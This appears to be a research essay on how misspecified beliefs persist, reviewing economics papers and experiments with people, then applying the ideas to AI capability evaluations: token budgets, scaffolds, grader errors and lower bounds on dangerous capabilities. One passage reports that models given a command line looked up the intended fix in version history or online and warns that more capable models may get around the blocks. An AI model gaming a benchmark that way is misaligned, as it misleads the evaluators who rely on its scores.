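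Her early results contradict her belief. When she was still studying for five extra answers, she got 7.5 marks, but under her settled belief she should have got 7.0. Such results are few compared with the endless run of later ones, when her effort barely changed. Only a lasting change in effort would expose the error, and she sees no reason to make one. Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated test, one that looks at how fast her beliefs settled, might reveal the error. They couldn't determine whether it would, and they doubt that ordinary people run such tests.

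The check also doesn't compare her belief with an alternative. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) gives the learner a rival theory. She uses one theory at a time and switches if the other would have predicted her results better by some fixed factor, such as 20. The rival may be true. Ba asks whether a false theory can survive this, meaning that with positive probability the learner eventually sticks with it forever.

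A false theory can survive competition from a rival if two conditions hold. First, it must have a resting point where its predictions are exactly right and which the learner's own behaviour can lead her to. The overconfident student's stable belief is an example. Second, the learner must have found that resting point plausible from the start. With a factor of 20, she must initially give a probability of more than 1/20 to the beliefs that go with it. Otherwise a rival theory could replace it because of early results, before her effort and belief have come to match. So a good alternative theory may well rescue a student who began with an open mind about the professor, but may not rescue one who already suspected him of being harsh.

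In Ba's version of the effort problem, overconfidence can survive any rival, but for a wide range of parameters underconfidence can't. An earlier version of the paper attributes this to the feedback described above, in which overconfidence pushes the belief about φ further in the direction it was already going and underconfidence pushes it back. The result might help explain why psychologists find so many overconfident people, and it doesn't depend on the usual explanation, which is that people enjoy thinking well of themselves.

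### Learners who revise their view of themselves

The most obvious objection to the 2018 model is that it assumes the learner is certain of her ability, while real people change their minds about theirs. A student who keeps getting 6 marks will surely start to question her ability at some point.

Heidhues and colleagues have two replies. The first is that psychologists report that people are very reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves, and studies of chief executives find overconfidence even after years of feedback. The second is a variant of the model in which the learner starts out unsure about both ability and φ. Besides her output, she now sees a noisy measure of how much she contributed compared with the outside factor, and she perceives it with a bias in her own favour. The evidence for this bias includes a 1979 study by Ross and Sicoly, who asked married couples what share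 of the household chores each of them did. The answers typically added up to more than 100%.

In the matching task, her output is on average her ability plus the outside factor's contribution, and her relative contribution is on average her ability minus that same contribution. If she adds the two, the outside factor cancels and leaves twice her ability. But she sees her relative contribution as larger than it is by some amount, say 2. Her estimate of twice her ability is then 2 too high, so she comes to believe her ability is 1 higher than it is. The rest of the argument is the same as before, and she ends up with the same false belief about φ.

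This only partly answers the objection. The learner doesn't need to be certain of her ability from the beginning, but she must still be falsely certain that she sees her own contribution accurately. Heidhues and colleagues say they chose this assumption deliberately, because a learner who had no false certainties and kept learning until she knew her ability wouldn't stay overconfident, whereas many people do.

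*It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation* (Hestermann and Le Yaouanq, 2019) drops the assumption that the learner is certain of a false belief about her ability. Her chance of success at each attempt depends on her ability and on her environment, such as which professor she has, and she knows neither. She may start out overconfident, but she rules nothing out and updates her beliefs about both using Bayes' rule.

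If the professor stays the same, the learner eventually knows her success rate exactly, but nothing more. Many combinations of ability and professor produce the same rate, and which of them she finds likely depends on her initial opinion. An overconfident learner therefore stays overconfident and keeps thinking too badly of the professor, even after infinitely many assignments. This is the identification problem of the previous sections, and it arises even if she is not falsely certain of her ability. She predicts her marks correctly, so her decisions under this professor are sound, but she will expect too much when she moves to another.

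If she gets a new professor every so often, she does learn her true ability, because she can blame some professors for her failures but not all of them. This relies on her knowing in advance how harsh professors are in general, which the model assumes. Without this knowledge, a student whose marks depend on her ability multiplied by the professor's leniency couldn't tell how able she is, because her results would fit a strong student in a harsh university as well as a weak student in a lenient one.

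In the last part of the paper, the learner decides for herself when to move on. Suppose students are either strong or weak and professors are either lenient or harsh. A strong student succeeds 80% of the time under a lenient professor, a weak one succeeds 20% of the time under a harsh one, and the two mixed cases both give 50%. A student who succeeds half the time can't tell which mixed case she is in. With these numbers, she will leave if she cares only about her next result and gave herself at least an even chance of being strong when she arrived.

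A weak student who is almost sure that she is strong finds a lenient professor, succeeds half the time, decides that he must be harsh, and leaves. She does this repeatedly, but each new professor also gives her evidence about her own ability. Eventually her confidence falls below the threshold and she stays with a lenient professor, which is the best she can do. A strong student who doubts herself and has a harsh professor also succeeds half the time. This is better than she expected, so she credits the professor and stays forever, although she could have succeeded 80% of the time with a lenient one. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq prove that this trap has a positive probability even for learners who plan ahead, and even for a confident student whose first attempts go badly. The trap requires a weak student with a lenient professor and a strong student with a harsh one to have the same success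 rate. With only two kinds of student and two kinds of professor, she could eventually use any difference between those rates to work out which case she was in.

Underconfidence causes the lasting harm in this model and overconfidence causes it in the 2018 model, because the learners can respond in different ways. An overconfident student who can only change how much she studies stays with the same professor and makes her data worse, while one who can change professors collects data that corrects her. Heidhues and colleagues also considered a learner who can quit, and they too found that overconfidence makes people leave good tasks too easily. But they suspected that moving between tasks would help preserve overconfidence, since each new task offers something new to blame. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's result suggests that this happens only when the person has no doubt at all. In their model,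 a weak student who is completely certain that she is strong keeps changing professors forever.

They also show that overconfidence doesn't always lead people to blame the outside factor. Suppose a project succeeds if either the manager or her employee is skilled. When it fails, a modest manager concludes that the employee is unskilled, but a manager who is convinced of her own skill can only blame bad luck, so she thinks no worse of him. Overconfidence always leads people to blame the outside factor when the chance of success is a sum or a product of the two causes. Marking fits this condition, since a student gets a mark when she answers correctly *and* the professor accepts the answer. A student who overrates herself will therefore judge the professor more harshly than a realistic student would, whatever her results.

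### When the evaluator holds the false belief

In *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, Echenique and Li (2025) study a false belief held by those judging the work, rather than by the person being judged, as in the cases so far. An evaluator, such as a school or an employer, assesses someone, and a market, such as future employers, rewards her according to the result. She knows her own ability. The evaluator and the market are certain of a wrong value for it, perhaps because of a stereotype, and try to learn how productive her effort is. The evaluator also chooses how closely to assess her. Closer assessment takes more resources but makes the result less noisy, so the market gives the result more weight and she has a reason to work harder.

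If an evaluator underestimates the ability of the person he is assessing, her results exceed his expectations and he concludes that her effort is very productive. He then finds it worthwhile to assess her more closely, so she works harder and effort accounts for more of her result. With more effort, a smaller error about productivity is enough to explain why her results are better than he expected. His belief about productivity settles at a single value, which is close to the truth if his initial error was small.

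If an assessor overestimates a worker's ability, her results fall short of what he expects. He concludes that her effort is not very productive, so he assesses her less closely. She then works less, and effort accounts for less of her result, so he needs an even lower estimate of its productivity to explain the same shortfall. His estimate can settle at more than one value, and some of these are far from the truth even when his initial error was tiny.

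In Echenique and Li's simplest version, suppose the true productivity of effort is 1 and the evaluator chooses an intensity of assessment equal to half the square of the productivity he believes in (on a scale where 0 is no information and 1 is no noise). Her effort adds the intensity times the square of her true productivity to the result. If he overestimates her ability by 0.05, his estimate of productivity can settle at 0.94, close to the true value, but if it starts below 0.34, it falls to the lowest value he considers possible. If he overestimates her ability by 0.15, his estimate cannot settle near the true value. Even starting from 1, it falls to 0.84, 0.76, 0.69, 0.61 and 0.43, and then to the lowest value he considers possible. If he underestimates her ability by 0.05, his estimate settles at 1.04 from any starting point.

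This result is close to that of the 2018 paper, in which overestimated ability also causes the feedback that makes things worse. One difference is that Heidhues and colleagues assume a single stable belief, while Echenique and Li allow several, so where an evaluator ends up can depend on where he started. Another is that the evaluator here can reduce the problem by looking more closely. In the example with an error of 0.05, suppose assessment becomes easier and he chooses an intensity of 0.8 times the squared productivity instead of 0.5 times. The good resting point then moves from 0.94 to 0.97. A minimum intensity of 0.2, whatever he believes, would remove the bad resting point. Echenique and Li show that a rule requiring the same intensity for every group of people can provide such a minimum, because the groups whose ability he underestimates keep the intensity up for everyone.

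Closer assessment can't remove the error completely. Even at an intensity of 1, where no noise is left, the evaluator in this example would settle at a productivity of about 0.975. He would know her total result exactly but would still subtract the wrong ability from it.

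## What experiments with people found

The learner in the 2018 model never doubts her ability and otherwise reasons perfectly, so real people may not reach the same conclusions. In experiments with paid subjects, overconfident people misjudged the outside factor, as the model predicts. It is harder to show that people's own reactions then make the error grow.

### A marker that halves the score

Marray and colleagues closely reproduced the student's situation. They recruited 226 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 189 after removing those who seemed inattentive. Each subject took five tests of eight verbal reasoning questions. A "computerised marker" gave one mark for every two correct answers. The subjects knew that it rejected a fixed share of correct answers, but not how large that share was. After each test they saw only their mark, and each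 mark earned them $0.05.

To find out how accurate subjects thought the marker was, the researchers had them bid after every test to take a bonus test, which would be marked accurately and pay $0.20 per correct answer. At the end, the computer picked one of the bids and drew a random price of up to $1.60. If the bid was at least that high, the subject took the bonus test and paid the price drawn, not her bid, so her best strategy was to bid exactly what she expected to earn. Suppose a subject gets four answers right, receives two marks and bids $1.20. She seems to think she would score six under accurate marking, so she must think the marker accepted two of her six correct answers, a rate of 0.33.

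Before seeing their first mark, subjects also guessed how many answers they had got right. The 149 who guessed too high counted as overconfident. The other 40, who guessed correctly or too low, made up the "underconfident" group.

After the first test, the overconfident subjects believed on average that the marker accepted 31.5% of correct answers, and the underconfident subjects believed it accepted 75.7%. The true rate was 50%. After the fifth test, the averages were 30.7% and 72.3%. Both groups were badly wrong in the directions the theory predicts, and four more tests hardly changed their beliefs.

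Marray and colleagues nevertheless report that the overconfident group's belief fell by 0.05. They got this figure by multiplying by five the 0.01 that each further round lowers the belief in their statistical model, given the belief in the round before. The plain average fell by only 0.008 between the first and last tests, which is not significant. Belief was probably higher in the three middle tests than in the first. The paper reports significant negative differences of almost 0.04 between the first test and each of these three, and a positive difference between the first and fifth. The positive difference matches the averages only if they subtracted the later belief from the earlier one, in which case a negative difference means that belief rose. The average belief over the whole experiment, 0.426, also suggests a rise, because it is above the average for all subjects after either the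 first test (0.41) or the last (0.40).

The statistical model also has problems. The version that the researchers prefer is valid only if its errors are uncorrelated two rounds apart. The test statistic for this is −2.75, outside the acceptable range of −1.96 to 1.96, although the paper describes the check as passed. Two other versions do pass and give a fall of 0.02 per round. But the versions disagree on the basic question of whether an unusually low belief tends to be followed by a high one, as in the preferred version, or by another low one, as in the other two.

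The evidence on effort is also weak. Overconfident subjects spent 47 seconds less on each successive test, and the others spent 33 seconds less. The difference of 14 seconds has a standard error of 9, so it is significant at the 10% level only in a one-sided test. Everyone gets faster with practice, and the overconfident subjects' scores did not fall as they sped up. In the theory, reduced effort must lower scores, because otherwise subjects have no further disappointment to blame on the marker.

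The theory predicts that the underconfident group's beliefs will bunch together over time. This pattern was clear only when the researchers left out the subjects who had guessed their score correctly.

### What the bids measure

A bigger concern is the measure of belief, which is the mark divided by the number of correct answers that the bid implies. As the mark is always half the number of correct answers, the measure is simply

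believed share = 0.5 × (actual correct answers / correct answers implied by the bid)

Anyone who bids too much will appear to distrust the marker, even if she has never thought about the marker's accuracy. She might bid high because she enjoys quizzes, or because she plans to try harder when each answer pays four times as much. Marray and colleagues acknowledge the effect of the higher pay, so they call their estimates an upper bound. They also removed subjects whose bids implied a share above 1, which excludes the highest beliefs.

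They measured confidence only once, from a test of eight questions. A subject who was unlucky on that test was more likely to count as overconfident, and her low mark also made her belief about the marker look low. When her luck returned to normal, her measured belief would rise, which could hide a real fall. Something similar may have happened in the other group, whose members were more likely to have been lucky at the start and whose scores fell by 0.17 correct answers per test.

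Even with a perfect measure, the experiment might have found little change in belief after the first test. In the earlier example, the student lost most of her faith in the professor after her first marks, and all the later marks lowered her estimate only from 0.30 to 0.28. The experiment didn't measure belief before the first mark, so it could have captured only that last fall of 0.02. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about the same size, so a fall that small would be very hard to detect.

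Marray and colleagues conclude that correcting people's opinions of themselves might not be worthwhile, because the effect they found is small. But that effect is only the change after the first test. If the bids reflect real beliefs, overconfident subjects were already wrong about the marker by 0.19 at that point, and correcting their opinions of themselves might have prevented that error too.

### Guessing a number

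Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, used the matching task, in which the learner tries to fit her action to the fundamental. They found clearer evidence, partly because they had a control condition. Their 171 subjects, all men and mostly students in Bonn, took an IQ test. A week later they played six rounds in which they had four attempts to guess a whole number from −10 to 10. After each guess, a subject saw a payoff which, apart from fixed scaling and a little noise, was

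28.6 × IQ rank + number − 0.48 × distance between guess and number

His rank, from 0 to 1, is the share of the group whose test results were no better than his. Printed tables showed which number would explain a payoff for any given rank, so he needed no arithmetic and was free to consider that his rank might be lower than he had thought.

Suppose the number is 0 and a man overrates his rank by 0.3, about the average among the overconfident subjects. Like everyone else, he is instructed to guess 0 first. His payoff is 8.6 lower than he expects, and if he is sure of his rank, he infers from the table that the number must be about −6. He then guesses −6, which is wrong and lowers his payoff by a further 2.9, so the table now points to about −10.

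In the control rounds, the payoff shown after the second and third guesses was still the one for the first guess, and the subjects knew this. The same man would keep reading −6 from his table. Everyone played three rounds of each kind, so differences between people can't explain differences between the conditions. On average, the guesses missed the number by these amounts:

| | Second guess | Third guess | Fourth guess |
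|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, new feedback each time | −3.7 | −4.2 | −4.5 |
| Overconfident, control | −3.1 | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| Underconfident, new feedback each time | +3.1 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| Underconfident, control | +3.4 | +3.0 | +3.1 |

New feedback made the overconfident subjects' guesses worse and the underconfident subjects' guesses better, as the theory predicts. By the fourth guess, the overconfident subjects were 1.8 further from the truth than in the control rounds. Part of that gap is probably chance, because it was already 0.6 at the second guess, when subjects had received the same information in both conditions. The gap grew by 1.2 between the second and fourth guesses, about two thirds of what the theory predicts. Subjects who misjudged their rank by more also ended up further from the truth. The 13 men who had judged their rank correctly stayed close to the truth throughout.

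The overconfident subjects' errors were about 40% smaller than they would have been if nobody had changed their mind about their rank. The share of all subjects with an accurate view of their rank rose from 7.6% before the guessing task to 25% afterwards. Among the overconfident, the average overestimate fell from 29 percentile points to 17, though about four in five still rated themselves too highly.

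Götte and Kozakiewicz also used each round's second guess to infer what the subject believed about his rank by then. With these updated beliefs, the theory explains 73.5% of the variation in the third and fourth guesses, compared with 52.3% with the beliefs stated at the start. Some improvement was to be expected, since a person's second guess would help to predict his next ones under almost any theory.

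A year later, 155 other men did the same task with payoffs that depended on someone else's IQ rank. Those who overrated the other person ended up 1.1 closer to the number than those who overrated themselves. They were also more likely to correct their mistake, with 27% arriving at an accurate view of the other man's rank, compared with 18% of those who had overrated themselves. Among those whose estimate was too low, 18% corrected their view of the other man and 30% their view of themselves. People seem to correct a mistake more easily when the correction flatters them. However, the researchers didn't assign subjects to the two versions at random, and the problem persisted even when the rank was someone else's.

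### A thousand rounds of investment

In *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, Özyılmaz (2023) used the formula from the student example, (a + e)φ − e²/2, with investment in place of studying and project quality in place of the marker. Ability was the subject's rank on a reasoning test, in five steps from 20 to 100. The 128 subjects each managed one project for 1,000 periods. They saw only whether the profit had beaten the company's expectations, which was more likely when the profit was high.

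Subjects received a "Statistician's Report" that listed, for each possible ability, the project quality that the results so far implied. A calculator then turned a subject's beliefs about her own ability into the best investment. These aids removed most of the ways people go wrong with probabilities and left subjects' opinions of themselves as the main source of error.

Özyılmaz counted 42 subjects as overconfident under a strict definition, which required that they give no probability to their true ability or anything below it. Towards the end, these subjects invested about 10 points too little on a scale from 0 to 100, while the others were about right on average. A perfect Bayesian with the same fixed beliefs would have invested about 17 points too little.

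Half of the subjects got feedback based on their own investments, and the other half got feedback based on a fixed investment of 100, whatever they chose. In theory the first group should do worse, because only they can get into the spiral. The last choices of overconfident subjects were 10.0 points too low in the first group and 11.6 points too low in the second. Özyılmaz concludes that learning from one's own choices did not make the error worse.

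But the comparison included only 42 people, so the difference has a margin of about nine points either way. Suppose someone has an ability of 40 but is sure it is 80, and her project has a quality of 50. In the long run she would invest 39 with fixed feedback and 32 with feedback on her own choices. The experiment could easily have missed that seven-point difference. Around the halfway mark, the subjects learning from their own choices were 7.7 points lower than the others, though that difference wasn't significant either.

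By the end, 22% of the overconfident group considered their true ability possible after giving it a probability of zero at the start, a change that a Bayesian could not have made. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, in *Mental Models and Learning*, studied a different mistake, ignoring how common something is to begin with, and found that it persisted despite plenty of feedback. They suggest that a wrong picture of the situation makes people confident in their first answer, so they pay less attention to what comes afterwards. Subjects in Özyılmaz's experiment could hardly avoid paying attention, because they had to enter their beliefs about themselves next to the latest report each time they made a choice.

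### Bias without a fixed belief

Galindo (2023), in *Learning with Misspecified Models*, compared several explanations for why many people remain overconfident even when they revise their opinion of themselves. The experiment used 86 students and quizzes on six topics. A student's score on a quiz was low, medium or high, and so was an unknown outside factor. The score and the factor together determined how often each of three gambles succeeded, and the student had tables of all the probabilities.

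Some combinations could trap a person in a mistaken belief. Suppose a medium scorer thinks she is a high scorer, the outside factor is medium, and she chooses the low gamble. She succeeds 45% of the time, which is what a high scorer would expect if the outside factor were low. She concludes that it is low, which would make the low gamble the best choice, so she sticks with it. If she tried the middle gamble for a while, she would discover her mistake, because she would expect to succeed 35% of the time but would actually succeed 65% of the time.

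The students ended up in such a trap in only 17% of cases, and in 38% they learned which gamble was best. Galindo found that lopsided reactions to news explained their behaviour better than a fixed false belief. The students moved to lower gambles after disappointing results much more readily than a Bayesian would have, but they did not move back up after good results. One would expect this of people who credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on circumstances. Some students started with a correct view of their score and ended up overrating it, which someone with a fixed belief could not do.

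Galindo found no significant difference between students learning about their own score and students learning about someone else's, whereas Götte and Kozakiewicz did find one. Her measure of what students thought about the score was rougher, since she inferred it from which probability table they chose to open.

In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a task that tested coordination, where rewards depended sometimes on skill and sometimes on chance. People credited their successes to ability and their failures to chance, and this affected what they did next.

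The outside factor can also be another person. In *What to Blame?* (Coutts, Gerhards and Murad, 2024), feedback depended on both a subject's ability and a teammate's, and subjects updated their beliefs in a biased way. The bias disappeared when a random factor replaced the teammate. A further experiment showed more distortion when outcomes came from human actions. This suggests that people might judge a computerised marker more fairly than a professor, although Okamoto and colleagues found bias even when the alternative to skill was pure chance.

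Götte and Kozakiewicz, summarising an earlier version of the work, report that people updated more favourably about themselves than about their teammates, but did not blame their teammates for bad results. According to King's College London's *How we distort our beliefs about others for convenience*, overconfident people were if anything too content with their teammates and had little wish to change teams. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's overconfident student kept changing professors, and the evidence he gathered that way corrected him. Someone who is happy with her team never collects that evidence. Gerhards recommends that organisations reshuffle their teams from time to time, which would provide it even to people who would not choose to move.

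### How much the feedback loop adds

In the three experiments that tested the 2018 model, most of the overconfident subjects' error did not depend on the loop between their actions and their results. In the marking experiment, their belief was 0.185 too low after one test and 0.193 too low after five. In the guessing experiment, the error had reached 3.7 of its final 4.5 by the second guess, before anyone had received feedback on a guess they had chosen themselves. Özyılmaz's subjects made errors about as large when the feedback did not depend on their choices. Most of the error came from attributing a disappointing result to the wrong cause, which can happen even to someone who never changes what they do.

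Only Götte and Kozakiewicz clearly detected the loop, and their task was well suited to producing it. A wrong guess directly lowered the payoff, which in the example above moved the estimate from −6 to −10. In the student's case, the estimate moved by only 0.02 at the same step. Because that change is so small, an experiment on marking would need many more subjects, or a task in which effort matters more, to detect the loop.

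People lowered their opinion of themselves, which the model doesn't allow, and this weakened the errors more than anything else did. But few lowered it all the way to their true ability. After 1,000 periods of feedback and with a statistician's help, 78% of Özyılmaz's overconfident subjects still ruled out their true ability. His sessions lasted 105 minutes, so it's unclear whether these subjects would have corrected their beliefs over the months or years that a student or a manager has to learn.

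## What varying elicitation effort can and cannot reveal

The student who overrated herself never discovered her mistake because, once she had settled on how much to study, her marks matched her expectations. Heidhues and colleagues note that if someone forced her to alternate between two levels of effort, her marks would not match her beliefs. This would hold even if she were forced to do so less and less often, as long as it never stopped entirely.

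She thinks she would give 20 correct answers without studying, when she would actually give 10, and she thinks the professor accepts 28% of correct answers, when it is really 50%. So if she doesn't study, she expects 5.6 marks and gets 5. If she studies enough to add 10 correct answers, she expects 8.4 and gets 10.

A learner with no fixed opinion of her ability could use two levels of effort to calculate both unknowns. Leaving out the burden of studying, which she knows, her marks are

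score = φ(a + e)

Suppose she gets 3 marks when studying adds two correct answers (e = 2) and 5 marks when it adds six (e = 6). Four more correct answers brought two more marks, so φ = 0.5. At that rate, 3 marks mean six correct answers. Two of these came from studying, so a = 4.

The developer has too few equations to solve for all the unknowns. Testing the same model at another level of elicitation effort seems to fix this by adding an equation without adding an unknown.

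### When the return to effort is unknown

The student could do this calculation because she knew how many correct answers her studying added. Developers seldom know that. They know that they raised the token budget from one million to ten million, but not how many more tasks this allowed the model to solve, which is usually what they want to find out. The formula therefore needs another unknown, the return r on each unit of effort:

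score = φ(a + r·e)

Now very different graders and models produce the same scores:

| φ | a | r | Score at e = 2 | Score at e = 6 | Score at e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Halving φ while doubling both a and r leaves every score unchanged, so testing at even a hundred levels of effort wouldn't show which row is true. The scores identify only the products φ·a = 2 and φ·r = 0.5. Their ratio is 4, so this model's ability is equivalent to four units of effort, whatever the value of φ. Since φ can't be above 1, a is at least 2 and r is at least 0.5.

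Success probably rises with effort along a curve rather than a straight line, but that doesn't help separate model ability from grader error. Suppose one model has true success rates of 20%, 30% and 35% at three effort budgets, and a perfect grader scores it. A model with true rates of 40%, 60% and 70% would get the same scores from a grader that rejects half of all correct answers and every wrong one.

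Varying the effort can show whether it makes a difference. If the grader has the same error rates in both setups and J is above 0, a rise in the score means the true success rate rose by at least as much, just as with the gap between two models. If the score doesn't change, either the extra effort achieved nothing or the grader is close to useless.

### Two meanings of ability

In the student's formula, a is what she gets right without studying. A model has no such baseline, because even a bare question with a short token limit is a setup that somebody chose. People who talk about a model's ability usually mean either its *potential*, which is the highest true success rate that any elicitation could achieve, or its performance in a stated setup, which is θ at a particular level of effort.

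Whether a model's performance in a particular setup or its potential matters more depends on the decision. A company choosing a model for its help desk needs to know how the model performs in its own setup. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know the model's potential, because attackers may be better at elicitation than the testers were. McFadyen and colleagues similarly distinguish large budgets, which help show what well-resourced users could achieve, from small ones, which help show what everyone else could.

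Evaluators often call a score a lower bound on a model's potential, because the best possible setup must do at least as well as the one they tested. According to *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 post from the AI Security Institute, a score is a lower bound if it is still rising when the testers stop adding tokens. A score that has stopped rising may also be a lower bound, since a different scaffold might raise it further. A high score can therefore show that a model is able to do something, but a low score can't rule that ability out.

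This reasoning is about the true success rate, however, and testers see only the score. A grader that rejects correct answers does no harm here, because it makes the score lower and the bound more cautious. A grader that accepts wrong answers can push the score above the model's potential. If it accepts at most a share f of wrong answers, the most that the score can be is θ + f(1 − θ), and so

θ ≥ (p − f) / (1 − f)

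With f = 5%, a score of 60% implies a true success rate of at least about 58%, but a score of 6% implies a rate of at least only about 1%. False passes therefore matter most on the hardest tasks, where even a few successes would be notable.

The lower-bound claim is safest for tasks like AISI's "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a secret string, because a wrong answer will almost never match the string. The claim is less safe for Humanity's Last Exam, where McFadyen and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. Testers who report the best score from many setups also have to allow for luck, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

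### How much the token budget matters

A model's score can be far below its potential. In AISI's cyber exercises, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. This exercise simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

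Results like these affect a popular measure of progress, the *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from the evaluation group METR, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. For the leading models on its cyber tasks, AISI estimated an 80% horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI's explanation is that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

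Newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do. Across the past year's models, AISI's estimated trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Giving every model the same budget therefore doesn't make a comparison neutral. A shared grader with constant error rates shrinks all gaps between models by the same factor, but a shared small budget shrinks the newest models' lead the most. Developers also can't assume that extra effort will help a new model as much as it helped an old one.

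The gain from a larger token budget also depends on the starting budget and the benchmark. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. One of them was SWE-Bench Pro, where McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain from going from 16 million to 30 million. But on the two simulated attacks in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance kept rising by similar amounts each time the budget was multiplied, with no plateau.

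The largest amount of computation that a model used on any one task during training may not be a natural limit on its potential. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving far beyond that amount. He thinks this makes evaluations of dangerous capabilities much harder, and expects the effect to grow as developers get better at managing long runs and teams of models.

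A model may also put in less effort than its token budget allows. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback, about 94% of FrontierMath runs ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and 6% because it ran out of tokens.

### How much the scaffold matters

In February 2026, METR checked whether it was underestimating models by testing them in its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It found no significant difference. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of random resamples of the data, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with METR's more elaborate scaffold in 14.5%. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

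METR suggests that people mostly use these products interactively, checking the work as it proceeds, whereas in its tests the model works without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

The comparison also revealed that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR re-scored them. A change of scaffold can therefore change the format of the answers, and with it the grader's sensitivity, so a difference in scores may not come from elicitation alone. METR found these errors by inspecting tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffolds, so the corrections could only help the two products. The products still showed no advantage, which makes the result more convincing.

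The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, found much larger differences on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Codex with Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model a command line and no other tools, and both with the figures that the developers had published:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
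| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not tested | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not tested | 51.6% |

Switching from Terminus-2 to Codex added 14.7 points for the smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano, but only 4.2 for the largest, the full GPT-5.4. This narrowed the gap between them from 13 points to less than 3. Nano and mini also swapped places, but the gaps between them are small enough to be due to chance.

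CAIS used one scaffold, Terminus-2, for every model on its leaderboard to make the comparison fair. But the same scaffold can elicit one model's ability well and another's badly. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6 points with Terminus-2 but trails it by 4 in the developers' own figures. Neither comparison is wrong, because the CAIS figures measure performance in one stated setup, while the developers' figures may be closer to each model's potential.

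CAIS also reports that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2, although METR found that Codex gave the same model no gain over METR's own scaffold. The two comparisons used different tasks and different baselines. Codex may add a lot to Terminus-2's bare command line but little to METR's scaffold, which already has the model propose several actions and rate them before each step. A developer therefore can't use a single value for the effect of Codex in a formula.

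A scaffold can also raise a score by letting the model look up the answer. CAIS found that models with a command line could search a project's version history, or the internet, for the fix its programmers had written. Even a perfect grader would accept a copied fix, because it is correct, but it is little evidence that the model can repair software. CAIS hid the history and blocked the relevant websites, but warns that more capable models may find ways around these measures.

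With effects this large, a score means little unless the testers describe their setup, and most published papers leave out basic parts of it. *Frontier Lag* audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among those testing reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the test. Yet the audit estimates that about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. If the grader is good, readers can still treat a high score from an undescribed setup as a lower bound on the model's potential, but they can learn almost nothing from a low score.

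### More attempts against an imperfect grader

One of the simplest ways to increase elicitation effort is to let the model try again. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers per run and, on tasks marked right or wrong, gave full credit if any answer was correct. Compared with counting only the first answer, this raised scores by amounts ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points with feedback after each answer on whether it was right, and 9 points without it.

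Gains like these can come from the grader instead of the model. Suppose that a model always solves half of the tasks and can never solve the other half, and that each wrong answer has an independent 5% chance of passing. With one try per task, the score is 50% plus 5% of the other half, or 52.5%. With twenty tries, an impossible task fails every time with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so 64% of the impossible tasks count as solved:

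| Tries per task | Score | Tasks really solved | Share of passed tasks that are false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 61.3% | 50% | 18% |
| 20 | 82.1% | 50% | 39% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50% | 50% |

The model is no better at twenty tries than at one, but the specificity of the whole procedure has dropped from 95% to 36%, because a task now fails only if the grader rejects every wrong answer. The rule that a rise in the score means at least as large a rise in the true success rate doesn't apply here, since it assumes the error rates are the same in both setups.

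You can't detect the problem from the scores either. With a perfect grader, a model that always solves the easy half and solves each hard task on 5% of its tries would also score 52.5% with one try and 82.1% with twenty. The two cases would match at any number of tries, but in this one the gain is real. To tell them apart, someone has to check whether the answers that passed are correct.

The calculation assumes that false passes are independent. If the grader instead accepted every wrong answer on one impossible task in twenty and none on the others, the score would stay at 52.5% however often the model tried. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget into ten separate attempts helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the two benchmarks they graded with an LLM judge. False passes would produce this pattern, but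 the researchers checked separately and concluded that the judge's unreliability was not the cause.

### Choosing an answer with an imperfect grader

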